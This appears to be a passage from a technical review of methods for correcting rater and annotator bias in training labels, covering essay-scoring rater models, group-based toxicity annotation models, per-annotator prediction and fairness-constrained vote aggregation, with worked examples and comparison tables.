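An earlier version of the trial, with 37 raters, helps explain why the engines agreed so well even without the correction. In *アノテータのバイアスに頑健な小論文自動採点手法* (Okano and Uto, 2020), two random draws of raw scores had a QWK of 0.41 with each other, and adjusting the scores for the raters' habits raised this to 0.45. The QWK between engines was 0.68 when they were trained on raw scores and 0.79 when they were trained on adjusted scores. Training alone therefore removed much of the disagreement, because random assignment had spread severe and lenient raters over all kinds of essay. The small rise from 0.41 to 0.45 also fits Zupanc and Štrumbelj's finding that essay raters' errors are mostly unreliability.

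All these figures measure stability, not accuracy. The 2021 paper also tested how well the method predicts individual raters' scores. For BERT, the correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.77 and QWK stayed about the same. But the rater model, unlike the ordinary engine, could use the severity of the rater whose score it was predicting. Neither trial compared the engines' scores with those of an independent expert panel.

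### A penalty that every rater applies

In the example with four essays, suppose essay A is in a dialect and deserves 3.5. The harsh rater takes off 1 point for severity and half a point for the dialect, and gives it a 2. The lenient rater adds 1 point, takes off the same half point, and gives it a 4. These are the scores in the table, so the model's estimates don't change and essay A's adjusted score is still 3. The correction removes the difference between the raters but not the half-point penalty they share.

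If only some raters penalise the dialect, a developer could give each rater a separate severity for dialect essays, but that would still show only how the raters differ from one another.

The model also needs overlap in raters and writers across groups of essays. Uto and Aramaki split the essays so that strong writers had lenient raters and weak writers had a separate, harsher panel. The second group's true average quality was −0.71 on the model's scale. When they fitted the model to that group alone, the estimate was 0.01, because the model assumes that quality averages zero. The raters' average severity rose to compensate, from −1.01 to −0.26.

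They tried to solve this by training an engine on the first group's essays and using it to estimate the quality of the second group's. This reduced the typical error in estimated essay quality from 0.77 to 0.45, about as much as having both panels score the same ten writers. However, if the first panel disliked the second group's dialect, the engine's estimates would carry that dislike into the comparison.

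Treating each rater's severity as fixed is a further simplification. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* let severity vary from day to day for raters who marked 134 essays over four days. By contrast, *Neural Networks or Linguistic Features* simplified the two-step method by correcting only for severity, to keep the model manageable.

Zupanc and Štrumbelj suggested that examiners could use a rater model to adjust students' final grades, but thought legal obstacles made this unlikely. Adjusting the labels on training essays does not change any student's existing grade, so it may meet less resistance.

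### Estimating bias by annotator group

Crowdworkers often label only a few texts each, too few to estimate a person's habits reliably. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, therefore also use information from people with similar backgrounds. Native and non-native English speakers labelled some of the same comments in the Wikipedia toxicity data, and the native speakers marked 16.9% of these as toxic, compared with 11.8% for the non-native speakers.

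Their method, GroupAnno, describes each annotator by a sensitivity (the chance of marking a toxic comment toxic) and a specificity (the chance of marking a harmless one harmless). Each is a sum:

annotator's rate = overall average + effects of the annotator's groups + individual deviation.

For an annotator with few labels, the estimate depends mostly on the group effects. The method starts from the majority vote and then repeats two steps. It uses the annotators' current rates and the classifier's current output to calculate the probability that each comment is toxic, then uses those probabilities to update the rates and retrain the classifier.

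The first step can produce a result that goes against the majority. Suppose the classifier gives a comment a 50% chance of being toxic. One annotator, with a sensitivity of 0.9, marks it toxic, and two with a sensitivity of 0.5 do not. All three have a specificity of 0.95. These votes have a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225 if the comment is toxic and 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 if it is harmless. The comment's chance of being toxic is therefore 0.225/(0.225 + 0.045), or 83%. The two "no" votes carry less weight because they come from people who miss half of all toxic comments.

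Liu and colleagues first tested GroupAnno on artificial data, where it recovered the true labels with 92% to 93% accuracy. Majority voting reached 73% to 75%, but the test put it at a disadvantage because some of the simulated annotator groups were wrong more often than right. A method that modelled individual annotators without their groups reached 91% to 92%, so modelling group membership added about one percentage point.

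The methods differed little on the Wikipedia comments. The classifiers' F1 was 0.951 to 0.955 with majority voting, 0.957 to 0.960 with models of individual annotators, and 0.961 to 0.968 with GroupAnno. The test labels were majority votes on comments where more than 80% of annotators had agreed. The test set therefore leaves out contested comments, where group differences should matter most, and counts any widely shared mistake as correct.

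A further test used meeting transcripts, with test labels that five annotators had settled by discussion. GroupAnno classified 86.9% of 332 passages correctly and the method without groups 86.4%, a difference of about two passages. The gains are consistent across datasets, but the evidence that demographic information adds much to individual records is weak. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues with a similar implication. In that study, models given annotators' backgrounds often improved because they learned individual habits, not patterns common to a group.

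### Predicting each annotator's label

GroupAnno still assumes one true label per comment. Other researchers drop that assumption and train a model to predict how each annotator would label a text.

Majority voting discards both how many annotators disagreed and who they were, and training on the share of votes restores only the number. Suppose three of ten annotators speak a dialect and label its greetings harmless, while the other seven label them toxic. The share of toxic votes is 0.7 for every greeting, and the training data doesn't show that the same three people disagreed each time.

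Rodrigues and Pereira's Crowd Layer (2018) learns directly from each annotator's separate labels. Davani and colleagues (2022) treated each annotator's labels as a separate task for one shared model. According to Ren and colleagues, such methods have predicted majority labels about as well as ordinary training, and sometimes better, while better indicating where people disagree.

Ren and colleagues applied the idea to 35,108 tweets. Three to eight of 23 trained annotators had labelled each tweet for five moral themes, such as care/harm and fairness/cheating. A shared BERT model turns the tweet into a list of numbers, and a separate final layer for each annotator converts these into a label. In the simpler version, this layer only makes each label more or less likely for that annotator. In the larger version, each annotator has 771 adjustable numbers, so the model can learn which content that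 person reacts to.

| Moral theme | Ordinary BERT | Simple annotator layer | Larger annotator layer | Gain from larger layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

The figures are macro-F1 scores for predicting individual annotators' labels on new tweets. An ordinary model predicts the same label for every annotator, so it is wrong for at least one of them whenever they disagree. The gain of 10.2 points is good evidence that much of the disagreement is systematic. The larger layer outperformed the simple one, which suggests that annotators differ in what they react to as well as in how readily they apply a label.

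Modeling annotators individually does not necessarily make the labels less biased. If an annotator is prejudiced, the model learns to predict the prejudice. Some groups of annotators also labeled few or no tweets in common, so part of what the model learned about a person may reflect the tweets that person received. The model has layers only for its 23 annotators, though Ren and colleagues mention work by Golazizian and colleagues (2024) on adding new people using a few labels from each.

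### Aggregation under a fairness constraint

Most developers need one final label per text, and the way they combine votes can change the size of a bias. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, worked out when majority voting reduces a gap between groups and when it increases it.

Majority voting exaggerates a tendency that annotators share when the tendency pushes one group's chance of being flagged above one half. Suppose each annotator independently has a 60% chance of flagging any comment in a dialect and a 40% chance of flagging any other comment. One annotator's labels then have a gap of 20 percentage points. A majority vote of three annotators widens the gap to 30 points, and a vote of eleven widens it to 51. Averaging the votes instead would keep the gap at 20 points. If the chances were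 30% and 10%, a majority vote of eleven would shrink the gap to about 8 points.

Singer and colleagues prove that, as a crowd grows, the gap in its majority vote approaches the gap in the true labels if enough annotators are reliable on every kind of text. In the worst case, where all the others are always wrong, annotators who are right at least 75% of the time must make up more than two-thirds of the crowd. The proof also assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the text and its group are known. A prejudice that makes most annotators wrong about a dialect violates the first condition, and adding annotators then makes the result worse.

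Their correction, FairCrowd, changes the share of votes needed for a positive label in each group. Suppose a fifth of the comments are in the dialect and each comment has five annotators. One setting raises the threshold to 62.5% for dialect comments and lowers it to 46.9% for the rest. A dialect comment then needs four votes to count as toxic, while any other comment still needs three. Because five votes allow only six shares, there may be no threshold that produces exactly the permitted gap, so the method labels some borderline comments at random.

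Singer and colleagues report that FairCrowd outperformed earlier methods on artificial data and on two real datasets, including one of toxic comments. They chose demographic parity as the target because it can be checked without true labels. Like reweighting whole groups, this target requires assuming that the groups deserve positive labels equally often.

### What information each method needs

The choice of method depends largely on what the developer has recorded.

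| Method | Who gave each label | Group of each text or writer | Trusted labels | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by group | No | Yes | No | The true labels meet the fairness constraint |
| Reweighting by phrase | No | No | No | Strong links between phrases and labels are mostly misleading |
| Fine-tuning on trusted labels | No | No | Yes | The trusted labels are less biased |
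| Rater model | Yes | No | No | Raters' severities balance out |
| Annotator-group model | Yes, with demographic details | No | No | Annotators are right often enough to identify the true labels |
| Separate predictions for annotators | Yes | No | No | None about the truth, but someone must choose whose predictions to use |
| Fair aggregation | No, but every vote | Yes | No | Groups deserve positive labels equally often |

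Annotator identities are easy to record during labelling but often impossible to recover later, as Okano and Uto found when they had to pay to have 1,805 essays scored again. A random code for each annotator is enough for a rater model. Writers' group membership is harder to obtain, because few collections of online comments record who wrote them, and estimates of dialect from wording can confuse dialect with the words that annotators react to.

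Only trusted labels add evidence from outside the original panel. The other methods reuse the panel's judgements, so they can remove a bias that every annotator shares only by assuming how the groups' true labels compare or which associations are false. A developer with a modest budget could use a rater model to remove differences in severity between annotators, then use a few hundred texts labelled by people who know the dialect to check whether a penalty shared by all the annotators remains.

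### Whose labels count

When a model predicts a separate label for each annotator, the developer must decide how to use those labels. Suppose the three dialect speakers in a panel of ten each have a predicted 10% chance of calling a comment toxic, and the other seven each have a 70% chance. The average over all ten is 52%, so a filter with a 50% threshold removes the comment. Giving the two groups equal weight lowers the average to 40%, and counting only the dialect speakers lowers it to 10%, so the comment stays in both cases.

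None of these rules follows from the data. Weighting all annotators equally favours whichever group the developer recruited most. Matching the weights to the national population would let the majority outvote a small community on that community's own language. Suvarna and colleagues' proposal, to rely on the group that a post targets, suits insults better than dialect, because the person most at risk from a wrong decision about dialect is the writer. The proposal also doesn't specify what to do when members of the group disagree, as Chance and colleagues' annotators did about reclaimed slurs.

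Majority voting involves the same choice, but it is made during recruitment, where users of the filter cannot see it. With separate predictions, a platform can at least publish its rule and test how many decisions a different rule would change. Okano and Uto's method also contains such a rule, because it converts essay quality into the average score of all 38 raters, which makes that panel's average severity the standard.

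The case for keeping annotators separate is weaker for exams than for judgements about toxicity or morality. Students who take the same test are entitled to the same standard, which the scoring guide sets out, so the engine should not preserve the harshness of a rater who scores a point too low. On toxicity and moral questions, two careful people can disagree without either being mistaken. The people responsible for the platform's rules and the communities that live under them should decide whom to follow.
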